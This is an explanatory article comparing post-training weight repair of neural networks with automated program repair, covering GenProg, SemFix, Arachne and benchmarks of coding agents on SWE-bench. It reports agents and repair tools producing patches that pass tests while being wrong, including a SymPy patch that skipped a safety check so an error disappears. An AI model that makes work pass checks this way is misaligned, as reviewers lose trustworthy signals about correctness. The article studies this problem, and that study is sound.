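# Localized repair of neural networks compared with automated program repair

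## What does it mean to repair a program, and what does it mean to repair a neural network?

Automated program repair is a branch of software engineering that builds tools to correct faulty source code with little or no help from a programmer. Localized repair applies the same idea to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets during training by working through examples. A localized repair changes a small, chosen set of those numbers after training to correct a given kind of error. Several of its methods come directly from program repair. Researchers have tried them mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, so there is less evidence about other kinds of network.

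### A small network and one of its errors

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, a paper named after the repair method it introduces, trained a classifier small enough to describe in full. It sorts pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of grey-scale images of clothing, into ten categories such as shirt, coat and sandal. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. These go to a layer of 100 neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation:

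$$o_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{i,j}\, o_i\Big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the *i*-th incoming number, $w_{i,j}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron *j*, $b_j$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. A final layer with one neuron per category combines the 100 activations in a similar way and converts the ten results into shares that add up to 1. The category with the largest share is the network's answer. The two layers have 784 × 100 and 100 × 10 connections, so the network has 79,400 weights.

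Training sets these weights. For each training picture, the program computes a loss, a number that is close to zero when the correct category receives nearly the whole share and large when it receives little. It also computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and makes many passes over the 60,000 training pictures in this way. Sohn and colleagues stopped once 100 further passes had brought no improvement. The finished network correctly labelled 95.69% of the training pictures and 89.30% of 10,000 test pictures it had not been trained on. The most frequent of its 1,070 test errors was labelling a shirt as a T-shirt.

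Someone who wants fewer shirts labelled as T-shirts could retrain all the network's weights, either from scratch or from their present values, on changed or added data, such as more pictures of shirts. Fine-tuning is further gradient training of an already trained network, on all its weights or a chosen part. Localized repair means searching for a small part of the network involved in the shirt error and changing only that part. On this classifier, Arachne selected about eight weights on average. The new values form a weight patch. The categories overlap, since fine-tuning a small chosen part is one way to carry out a localized repair.

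The usual argument for local repair is that retraining aims at overall accuracy, so it can raise the average without fixing a particular error, and good additional data is expensive to prepare. Some errors also matter more than others. Sohn and colleagues note that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit is more dangerous than a mistake about parking. They do not propose repair as a replacement for training, though. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two as complementary, with retraining for general improvement when time and data allow, and repair for a controlled change when they do not.

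### Bugs, tests and patches in code

Suppose a shop gives a 5% discount on orders of ten items or more, and a programmer writes this:

```
def discount(quantity):
    if quantity > 10:
        return 0.05
    return 0
```

An order of exactly ten items gets no discount. A test exposes the bug if it runs the function on the input 10 and compares the result with 0.05. Programmers collect such tests in a test suite, where each test contains an input, the conditions for running the test and the result the specification requires. The patch adds one character, changing `>` to `>=`. The programmer then runs the whole suite again, because a patch can cause a regression, a case that worked before the change and fails after it.

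*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes in general terms the chain that connects the typing mistake to the failing test. A defect in the code, once executed, produces a wrong value in the program's state, called an infection. The infection may spread until someone can observe a failure. Every failure results from an infection, and every infection from a defect. In the example, the comparison yields "false" for the input 10 because somebody wrote the wrong sign.

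The chain is reliable only in that direction. A defect may never execute, and later steps may mask an infection, so passing every test does not prove the code correct. An automated repair tool may therefore produce a plausible patch, meaning one that passes every available test but may still be wrong.

Repair tools generally start by looking for the defect. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, describe this step as taking a faulty program and its tests and returning a ranked list of suspicious lines, methods or files. The ranking can be poor, but the defect normally has a location in the code.

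### Does a wrong answer imply a fault?

Nothing in the clothing classifier obviously corresponds to the mistyped sign. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the Arachne paper, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) write that people introduce faults into code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and developers expect some of it. In the later version, Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network can be said to contain a fault at all. They leave the question open and use the word "fault" for convenience.

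The classifier mislabels about 4% of the pictures it was trained on, roughly 2,600 of them, even though the training data included the right label for each. Training lowered the average loss over 60,000 pictures, and weights that do well on average can do badly on particular shirts. Perhaps no single weight is "wrong" in any sense beyond this. Morovati and colleagues hold that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since a statistical model cannot guarantee full accuracy, and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes the same view. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) write that not all tests pass with a trained network. Drawing largely on experience at Fujitsu, they add that customers may still apply the quality requirements they know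 from conventional software.

A weaker idea of location avoids the objection. A repair method can search for weights whose change would correct the error with little harm to the network's other behavior, without assuming that those weights caused the error. The later Arachne paper similarly describes looking for weights on which it can generate effective patches. Experiments are then needed to find out whether a few such weights exist for a given error.

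Unlike naturally occurring errors, planted faults have a known location that a localization method can be checked against. To test their localization step, Sohn and colleagues picked one weight at random and added noise to it until the network's behaviour changed on at least 0.1% of the test inputs. They then checked whether the method could find the altered weight. The earlier version of the paper had instead produced errors by cutting training short, which makes a network worse but doesn't provide a known fault location.

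Successfully repairing a perturbed weight is limited evidence about the shirts. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice several weights contribute jointly to an error. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, go further and regard changes made to a network after training as unrealistic substitutes for developers' mistakes. A backdoor is also a planted fault, but a malicious one. It is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. A person introduces it, as with a bug in code, but that alone does not confine it to a few weights.

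### Repairing the weights or repairing the training code

In this literature, "fault" can also mean an ordinary bug in the code that people write to train a network. Morovati and colleagues reproduce a case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which a developer could not explain why a text classifier performed badly. The final layer divided its output among a list of categories, but the code specified a loss function intended for yes-or-no decisions, and the setting for measuring accuracy was also wrong. Both mistakes were in the last two lines of the script. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen types of similar faults, including a wrong learning rate (the size of the steps in training), a missing layer and faulty preparation of the data.

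To correct such a mistake, a developer edits the source code and runs the training again, which replaces every weight in the network. This is program repair, but testing a candidate patch requires training a network, and two runs of the same code can give different results. In their 2023 study, Kim and colleagues therefore counted a flaw as fixed only when the improvement across several runs was statistically significant.

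Localized repair changes a trained network and leaves the training program as it was. You, Mo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, where they class tools that debug training code as program repair and exclude them from their comparison of methods for repairing models. Under this distinction, retraining on better data counts as model repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) separates such data-driven methods from "model-internal" ones, which modify a subset of a trained network's parameters. Sohn and colleagues do not expect a weight patch to fix a network whose architecture (the number, kind and arrangement of its layers) is unsuitable for the task, in which case the code needs to change.

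### Counting what a repair corrects and what it breaks

A repair method works from examples, much as a programmer works from tests. Negative inputs are those that the network gets wrong and the repair should correct. Positive inputs are those it gets right and should keep right. Two measures follow. Let $M'$ be the repaired network, $I_{\text{mis}}$ the targeted errors of the original network and $I_{\text{cor}}$ the inputs that the original network got right, each input $x$ having a correct label $y$. Ishimoto and colleagues define:

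$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in I_{\text{mis}} : M'(x)=y\}|}{|I_{\text{mis}}|}$$

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in I_{\text{cor}} : M'(x)\neq y\}|}{|I_{\text{cor}}|}$$

The repair rate is the share of targeted errors that the repair fixes, and the break rate is the share of previously correct outputs that it makes wrong.

The clothing classifier labels 4,465 of 5,000 test pictures correctly and 535 incorrectly. Suppose that 60 of the errors are shirts labelled as T-shirts, and that a weight patch corrects 36 of them, spoils 45 of the 4,465 correct answers and leaves the correctness of every other answer unchanged. The patch's repair rate is 36/60, or 60%, and its break rate is 45/4,465, or about 1%. The network still makes more errors than before, 544 instead of 535, because the break rate applies to far more pictures than the repair rate does.

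Real repairs show the same imbalance. On one test problem, the method of Ishimoto and colleagues corrected on average 20 of 21 targeted errors in a larger image classifier, with a break rate of 0.9%. The network had classified about 9,100 of 10,000 test pictures correctly before the repair, so that rate means roughly 80 new errors. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how much worse the targeted errors are than the new ones.

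Both rates should be measured on inputs that the repair method has not seen. The repair set contains the inputs the method may use while it works, and the held-out set contains inputs excluded from both training and repair. A method that searches for weights to correct 60 particular shirts may find values that work only for those 60. This resembles patch overfitting in code, where a patch passes the tests used to build it but fails on other inputs. The break rate can be distorted in the same way, because many methods penalize a candidate patch for every positive input in the repair set that it breaks. Few broken inputs in the repair set may mean only that the search avoided breaking the ones it could check. Nakagawa and colleagues concluded from their own attempts that repair can use only known data and that preventing regressions on unknown data is inherently difficult.

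Researchers vary in how strictly they separate the data used for repair from the data used to judge it. In most of their experiments, Sohn and colleagues used half of the test pictures for repair and the other half to judge the result. But they had already used accuracy on the whole test set to choose which snapshot of the network to keep from training, so the second half was not fully independent. The study by You and colleagues kept four sets apart: one for training, one for repair, one for choosing among repaired versions and one for the final measurement. They did this because some earlier studies had used test data for the repair itself, which can make a method look better than it is. Even a clean held-out set may contain few relevant cases. The test problems of Ishimoto and colleagues had between 8 and 42 targeted errors, and with eight errors a single picture changes the repair rate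 by 12.5 percentage points.

Some studies report a negative flip rate instead of the break rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it as the share of all test inputs that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The break rate divides the same count by only the inputs the old network got right, so the negative flip rate equals the break rate multiplied by the old network's accuracy. In the clothing example it is 45/5,000, or 0.9%. The two rates are nearly equal when the old network is accurate, but they differ more as its accuracy falls. If the old network was right half the time, a negative flip rate of 2% means that the repair broke 4% of the inputs it had got right.

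Repair rates also need careful comparison, because their denominators differ. Ishimoto and colleagues divide by the errors of one targeted type, while You and colleagues consider all of a network's errors, including many that a narrowly aimed repair never tried to correct. The formula that You and colleagues print divides by all test inputs, right and wrong, but their results cannot follow it. They report a repair rate above 70% for a network that was wrong on only 2.1% of its inputs, which makes sense only as a share of the errors.

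## How does automated program repair make a patch, and how often is the patch right?

Program repair also has the problem of judging a repair by the examples that produced it, and researchers in that field have been measuring the effect for more than a decade. Much of that work concerns GenProg, a tool that repairs C programs. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe it in detail in *GenProg* (2012). GenProg needs a program's source code and test suite, but no formal statement of what the program should do. It generates many candidate patches, runs the tests on them and keeps those that do well, an approach called generate-and-validate.

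### How GenProg searches for a patch

Le Goues and colleagues illustrate the method with a small web server, nullhttpd. When a browser submits a form, it first sends the length of the data in bytes, and the server reserves that much memory without checking the number. An attacker who sends a negative length can write past the end of the reserved memory and crash the server or take it over. GenProg receives one failing test, which sends such a request and checks whether the server is still running, and one passing test, which requests an ordinary page and compares the result with the expected text.

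GenProg first records which statements each test executes. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) gives a statement a weight of 1.0 if only failing tests execute it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests do, and 0 if no test does. On the web server, the request for an ordinary page never reaches the lines that handle form data, so those lines get a weight of 1.0. The higher the weight, the more often the search tries to change the statement.

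To make a candidate, GenProg picks a statement at random according to these weights. It then deletes the statement, replaces it with another or inserts another before it. GenProg copies every added statement from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written it in another. This is true of nullhttpd, where a different function does check the length, and copying that check fixes the vulnerability. GenProg copies only statements whose variables exist at the new location. With this restriction, the share of candidates that did not compile fell from 32% to less than 10%.

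Each candidate is a list of such edits. GenProg runs each one on all the failing tests and a random sample of the passing ones, then scores it, counting a failing test that now passes twice as much as a passing test that still passes. It takes pairs of high-scoring candidates, joins their edit lists, drops each edit with a probability of one half, and mutates the result again. GenProg repeats this until a candidate passes the whole suite or time runs out. If a candidate passes, GenProg removes the edits it does not need to pass.

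The tests are GenProg's only information about what the program should do. Le Goues and colleagues show a variant of the web server in which the request-handling function returns immediately. This variant survives the attack because it no longer handles requests, and only the test for an ordinary page rules it out. Arachne, the weight-repair method from the previous section, follows the same general procedure but changes weights instead of statements.

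For the larger study, Le Goues and colleagues collected 105 bugs from eight open-source C programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They found the bugs by searching each program's history for changes that made a failing test pass, so every bug had mattered enough for a developer to fix. GenProg reportedly repaired 55 of the 105. On average, a successful repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 in rented computing time.

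### How many of the 55 repairs were correct?

Of the 55 bugs for which GenProg patches had been published, only two had a correct patch, according to Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the bugs, no published patch gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, and not what it output. The remaining 18 bugs, including the two with a correct patch, had a plausible patch, meaning one that gave the right output on those tests.

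Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or inserting an early return. Some of the patches removed safety checks and opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three, slightly better than GenProg.

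The benchmark was partly at fault. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did, so there was nothing to repair. When they corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that copied statements rarely contain the right fix. A later tool called SPR could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches. Another problem was that most bugs had a single failing test, which a candidate either passed or failed, so the score could not show whether the search was getting closer to a fix. A neural network's loss changes gradually as its weights change, which gives a search over weights more guidance.

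### A plausible patch that makes a program worse

A patch can overfit without deleting anything obvious. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), give the example of a student's function for finding the median, or middle value, of three numbers. Rewritten in Python, it reads:

```
def median(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or b < a < c or c < a < b:
        return a
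    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:
        return b
    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

The function handles five of the six possible orders of three different numbers. It has no case for *b* < *c* < *a*, so `median(8, 2, 6)` returns nothing. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg six tests, one of which failed for this reason. One of the patches it produced was:

```
def median(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:
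        return a
    if b < a:
        return c
    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:
        return b
    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

This version passes all six tests and now correctly returns 6 for (8, 2, 6). But it breaks two other orders that the student's version handled correctly, returning 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2). None of the six tests had three different numbers in either of those two orders, so GenProg could not detect the new errors.

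In a run with different random numbers, GenProg also found a patch that kept the original conditions and added a final `else: return c`. That patch is correct, because if neither *a* nor *b* is the median, *c* must be. When two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median, so the checks for equal numbers are correct too, although Smith and colleagues describe them as a remaining error. The tests did not distinguish between the two patches.

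To find out how common this is, Smith and colleagues used 998 buggy versions of six small programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave the repair tools one suite and held out the other for evaluation.

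GenProg found a patch for about 60% of the program versions it tried to repair. The median patch passed every test used to build it but only 75% of the held-out tests, and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools broke more of the behaviour checked by the held-out tests than they fixed. This is discouraging because software in use normally passes most of its tests. The percentages may not hold for large programs, since these programs were 13 to 24 lines long in the instructor's version and each test suite had at most ten tests.

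The students' own fixes also often failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. The students could read the requirements but saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. They were also beginners, so we can't infer from this result how often an experienced developer's fix is wrong.

### Solving for a missing expression

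Another family of tools calculates what the faulty expression has to equal and then looks for an expression that does. Nguyen, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *SemFix*, demonstrate this on an excerpt from a traffic collision avoidance system. In Python it amounts to:

```
def is_upward_preferred(inhibit, up_sep, down_sep):
    if inhibit:
        bias = down_sep      # should be up_sep + 100
    else:
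        bias = up_sep
    if bias > down_sep:
        return 1
    return 0
```

They give it five tests, of which tests 2 and 4 fail:

| Test | inhibit | up_sep | down_sep | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −20 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

SemFix begins by ranking the statements with a formula called Tarantula:

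$$\text{suspiciousness}(s) = \frac{\text{failed}(s)/F}{\text{passed}(s)/P + \text{failed}(s)/F}$$

Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute statement *s*, and *F* and *P* are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Both failing tests and one of the three passing tests execute the line `bias = down_sep`. The line's score is 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.75, the highest in the function, so SemFix tries it first.

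It replaces the right-hand side with an unknown function *f* of the three inputs. It then runs each test normally up to that line and from there follows both branches of the final comparison. The correct output for test 2 is 1, which the program returns only if `bias` is greater than 110, so *f*(1, 11, 110) must be greater than 110. Similarly, test 1 requires *f*(1, 0, 100) ≤ 100 and test 4 requires *f*(1, −20, 60) > 60. Tests 3 and 5 never reach the line, so they don't constrain *f*.

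A constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, now looks for *f*, starting with the simplest forms. No constant works, because it would have to be both above 110 and at most 100. Next the solver tries forms with one addition. If *f* is `up_sep` + *c*, with *c* a whole number, test 2 requires *c* to be at least 100 and test 1 requires at most 100. So *c* is 100 and *f* is `up_sep + 100`, which is the correct fix.

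The tests happen to allow only one value for the number. Without test 1, `up_sep + 500` would meet every remaining condition and still be wrong. So a solver can guarantee that a patch passes the tests, but not that it is right for other inputs. Researchers have posed similar problems for the weights of a network, which raise the same question about what the guarantee covers.

SemFix changes one statement at a time. On a set of small programs with planted bugs, it repaired three times as many versions as the genetic search did. *Angelix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2016) extended the approach to large programs and to bugs that need changes in several places. It replaces several suspicious expressions with unknowns at once and records which combinations of values would make each test pass. It then looks for expressions that produce those values while staying close to the original code.

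Mechtaev and colleagues tested Angelix on 82 of GenProg's 105 bugs, using corrected test scripts. Angelix patched 28 bugs, and 10 of those patches were equivalent to the developers' fix. SPR, which searches through candidate patches, patched 31, with 11 equivalent. Angelix deleted functionality in 21% of its patches, compared with 42% for SPR, but for both tools a little over a third of the patches were equivalent to the developers' fix.

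### Patching security holes

Angelix also repaired Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. The code copied as many bytes as the sender asked for without checking that the message was that long. Angelix added the condition `payload + 18 < length`, which for whole numbers is the same limit that OpenSSL's developers set. However, Angelix used four tests that Mechtaev and colleagues had added to cover cases missing from the developers' tests.

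Security vulnerabilities are somewhat easier to repair than bugs in general, since a patch that blocks an attack is useful even if it does not restore the intended behaviour. Qi and colleagues examined the patches of ClearView, a tool that learns which conditions always hold during a program's normal operation and enforces them when an attack would violate them. They judged that it patched nine of ten vulnerabilities and that at least four of the nine patches were correct. Another tool they describe, CodePhage, repaired ten defects by transferring checks from other applications. Both tools used more information than a test suite provides, which may explain why they did better than GenProg, whose deletions sometimes created vulnerabilities.

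### Repair by language models

Current tools mostly rely on language models, which have learned from large amounts of code and can write statements that appear nowhere in the faulty program. The simplest way to use one is still generate-and-validate, as in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025). The researchers told each model which function contained the bug and asked for up to 200 patches. They then removed duplicates, ran the test suite and manually compared the patches that passed with the developers' fix. Most of the plausible patches were among the first 30, so they reduced the limit to 30 in later experiments.

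An agent is a language model with tools that let it search and edit the project's files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. It doesn't need to be told where the fault is. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes a study in which successful runs balanced exploring the code, explaining the problem and checking the fix, while unsuccessful runs tended to repeat the same actions without adapting.

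The usual benchmark for agents has been SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects, and in particular SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 checked by human reviewers. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the model receives the code as it was before the fix and the users' description of the problem. Its patch should then pass two sets of tests. The first set failed before the developers' fix, and the second passed before it and is included to catch regressions. By early 2026 the best scores were around 80%.

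### How often are agents' patches wrong?

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, further tested the plausible patches of three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. Many of these failures are probably regressions, because the extra files mostly cover behaviour that the fix was not meant to change.

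Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests that would make an agent's patch behave differently from the developers' patch. It produced such tests for 29.6% of the plausible patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since the problem description often allows more than one solution. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. In 27.3% of the 77, the difference arose because the agent had changed more behaviour than the developers had. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimate that 11% of plausible patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

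One of their examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. In a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, creating the point (1, 2) caused the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The safety check took the imaginary part of each coordinate, and in this mode the result always counted as true, even when it was zero. The developers corrected the check's test for zero, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever the mode was on. The error disappeared, but in that mode the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Like GenProg's repairs by deletion more than a decade earlier, the patch removed a check, but it did so more selectively, in only one mode.

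Newer agents also produce wrong patches that pass the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by creating wrong patches that passed the existing tests and then writing tests to catch them. Among the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests, 19.78% failed the stronger ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The 19.78% rate is nearly twice Wang and colleagues' estimate, but the two are hard to compare because the first measures failures on stronger tests, while the second is extrapolated from patches that people judged certainly wrong.

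Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified but stopped recommending it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed. OpenAI's later post *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. A benchmark score therefore leaves out some right patches, as well as including some wrong ones. OpenAI also objected that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training.

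In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 agent-written patches from three projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Some rejections were for poor code quality, which doesn't make a patch incorrect, but others were for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the problem. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

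These figures give the share of patches that have at least one known error, so they don't correspond to the break rate of a repaired network, which is the share of inputs on which a single patch causes an error. A code patch that fails one test in a thousand counts as wrong, but a weight patch with a break rate of 0.1% would look very good.

### What makes a patch more likely to be right

More tests help repair tools produce better patches, within limits. Smith and colleagues gave their tools random samples of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a test suite, and the patches passed more held-out tests as the sample grew. Where the tests came from mattered even more. Patches built on the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built on the generated tests did on the instructor's, perhaps because the instructor wrote tests to cover each kind of input in the requirements.

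Generating the missing tests automatically is difficult because a test needs an expected result as well as an input, and a faulty program is an unreliable source for that result. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried two ways of adding generated tests on 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests often led to a different patch but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. Wang and colleagues could compare each patch with the developers' fix, but someone repairing a new bug has no such fix.

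Making GenProg's patches smaller by removing unnecessary edits did not reduce overfitting in Smith and colleagues' experiments. Combining several patches for the same bug and taking a majority vote on each output made little difference either. Information beyond the tests seems to matter more. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet, which learned from developers' past fixes which kinds of change tend to be correct, produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 GenProg bugs, compared with two for GenProg.

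Review catches errors that tests miss, but it takes time from people who know the code. The tests that Wang and colleagues generated can reduce that time, because they give the reviewer a specific input on which two patches behave differently. In the SymPy case, the generated test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. Without it, a reviewer would have had to read the definitions of two other functions to see what was wrong.

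The strongest assurance that a patch is right is a proof that the patched program meets a specification. Qi and colleagues cite AutoFix-E, which repairs programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers state what each function requires and what it guarantees. These statements let a tool check a patch against more than a handful of examples. But few programs include them. Smith and colleagues report that in March 2014 only 43 of 4,685 Python-related packages in the main Debian software collection depended on the most popular Python library for writing such statements. A proof also covers only the requirements that someone included in the specification.

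## How does Arachne repair a classifier by changing a few weights?

Arachne follows GenProg's general procedure, with negative inputs in place of failing tests and positive inputs in place of passing ones. It first chooses a few weights and then searches for new values for them.

Sohn and colleagues revised both steps between the 2019 preprint and the 2023 journal version. In the preprint, they considered only the weights leading into the final layer, because a change nearer the input affects more of the later calculations. They searched with particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate moves partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best position any candidate has found. In the journal version, they considered weights from every layer and searched with differential evolution.

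### Choosing the weights

The small clothing classifier has 79,400 weights, too many to search over together. Arachne therefore computes two numbers for each weight. The first, the gradient loss, is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, ignoring its sign. It is large if a slight change in the weight would change the loss a lot. The second, the forward impact, measures how much the weight contributes to the network's output:

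$$\text{forward impact}(w_{i,j}) = \frac{o_i\,w_{i,j}}{\sum_l o_l\,w_{l,j}} \cdot \frac{\partial O}{\partial o_j}$$

A weight's forward impact is the product of two factors. The first is the weight's share of everything that neuron *j* receives from the previous layer, calculated with average activations. The second is the rate at which the final output *O* changes with the activation of neuron *j*. Suppose a neuron receives a total of 1.5, of which 0.6 comes through the weight, and the output changes by 0.5 for each unit of the neuron's activation. The forward impact is then 0.6/1.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

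Arachne calculates both numbers on the negative inputs and again on an equally large random sample of positive inputs. It then combines the two values of each measure:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{value on negative inputs}}{1 + \text{value on positive inputs}}$$

The ratio is higher for weights that matter for the errors but not for the correct answers, just as GenProg favours statements that only failing tests execute. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the comparison between negative and positive inputs, because when the value on the positive inputs is far below 1, the ratio nearly equals the value on the negative inputs alone.

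Each weight now has two ratios, and Arachne doesn't add them up. It keeps every weight for which no other weight is higher on both, a set known as the Pareto front. With four imaginary weights, this works as follows:

| Weight | Gradient-loss ratio | Forward-impact ratio | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | No, B is higher on both |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |

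Arachne does not require anyone to decide in advance how many weights to change. When Sohn and colleagues repaired randomly chosen errors, the front contained an average of 7.6 weights for the clothing classifier, and 11.6 and 14.3 for two other image classifiers. The rule always keeps the weight with the highest gradient-loss ratio, however small its forward impact.

### Searching for new values

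If Arachne has chosen three weights, a candidate patch is a list of three numbers. Differential evolution starts with 100 such lists. Arachne draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in the same layer. The search therefore begins with values typical of the layer, which may not be close to the weight's trained value.

In every generation, the method tries to replace each candidate *X* with a new one, *V*. It picks three other candidates at random, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and calculates for each position *i*:

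$$v_i = x_{1,i} + F\,(x_{2,i} - x_{3,i})$$

*F* is a random number between 0.5 and 1, drawn anew in each generation. Each position takes its new value with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise keeps the value from *X*, but at least one position always changes. Here is one step with invented numbers and *F* = 0.8:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current candidate *X* | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
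| $X_1$ | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| $X_2$ | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| $X_3$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Result of the formula | 0.52 | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| New candidate *V*, if positions 1 and 3 change | 0.52 | −0.40 | 0.22 |

For the first weight, the calculation is 0.20 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.52. Arachne then puts the three values of *V* into the network, runs the repair set through it and computes a fitness score. *V* replaces *X* if its score is at least as high as *X*'s. As the search approaches good values, the differences between candidates shrink, so the steps become smaller. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the best candidate has not changed for ten.

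### Scoring a candidate

An input that the patched network classifies correctly scores 1. Any other input scores 1/(1 + loss), which is always less than 1. The fitness of a candidate *X* is a weighted sum over the positive and negative inputs:

$$\text{fitness}(X) = \sum_{i \in I_{\text{pos}}} \text{score}(i,X) + \alpha \sum_{i \in I_{\text{neg}}} \text{score}(i,X)$$

For example, if the network labels a shirt as a T-shirt and gives the correct category a share of 0.2, the loss is the negative logarithm of that share, 1.61, and the score is 0.38. If a candidate raises the share to 0.4, the score rises to 0.52, even if "T-shirt" still has the largest share at 0.5. The search can therefore favor candidates that bring the network closer to the right answer before any of them reach it. Once the answer is right, the score stays at 1, so making the network more confident about pictures it already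 classifies correctly doesn't improve a candidate's score.

The number α sets how much the errors count compared with the correct answers. Sohn and colleagues normally used 10, so correcting the shirt adds 10 × (1 − 0.38), or about 6.2, to the fitness. Suppose the candidate also breaks a picture that was previously right, but the correct category still has a share of 0.45. That picture's score falls from 1 to 0.56, a loss of 0.44. The search would therefore accept a candidate that corrects the shirt but breaks up to 13 such pictures. RepTran, a later method by Ishimoto and colleagues, uses the same scores but averages them within each group, so the balance no longer depends on the number of positive inputs.

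Arachne limits the number of weights it changes, but the formula does not penalize large changes to them. Only the positive inputs protect against changing the weights too much.

### Finding a weight that is known to be wrong

In their test with one deliberately altered weight, Sohn and colleagues checked how high that weight ranked. They chose it only from weights with an above-average effect on the output, which probably made it easier to find. They used the clothing classifier, a classifier for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog and ship) and one for photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

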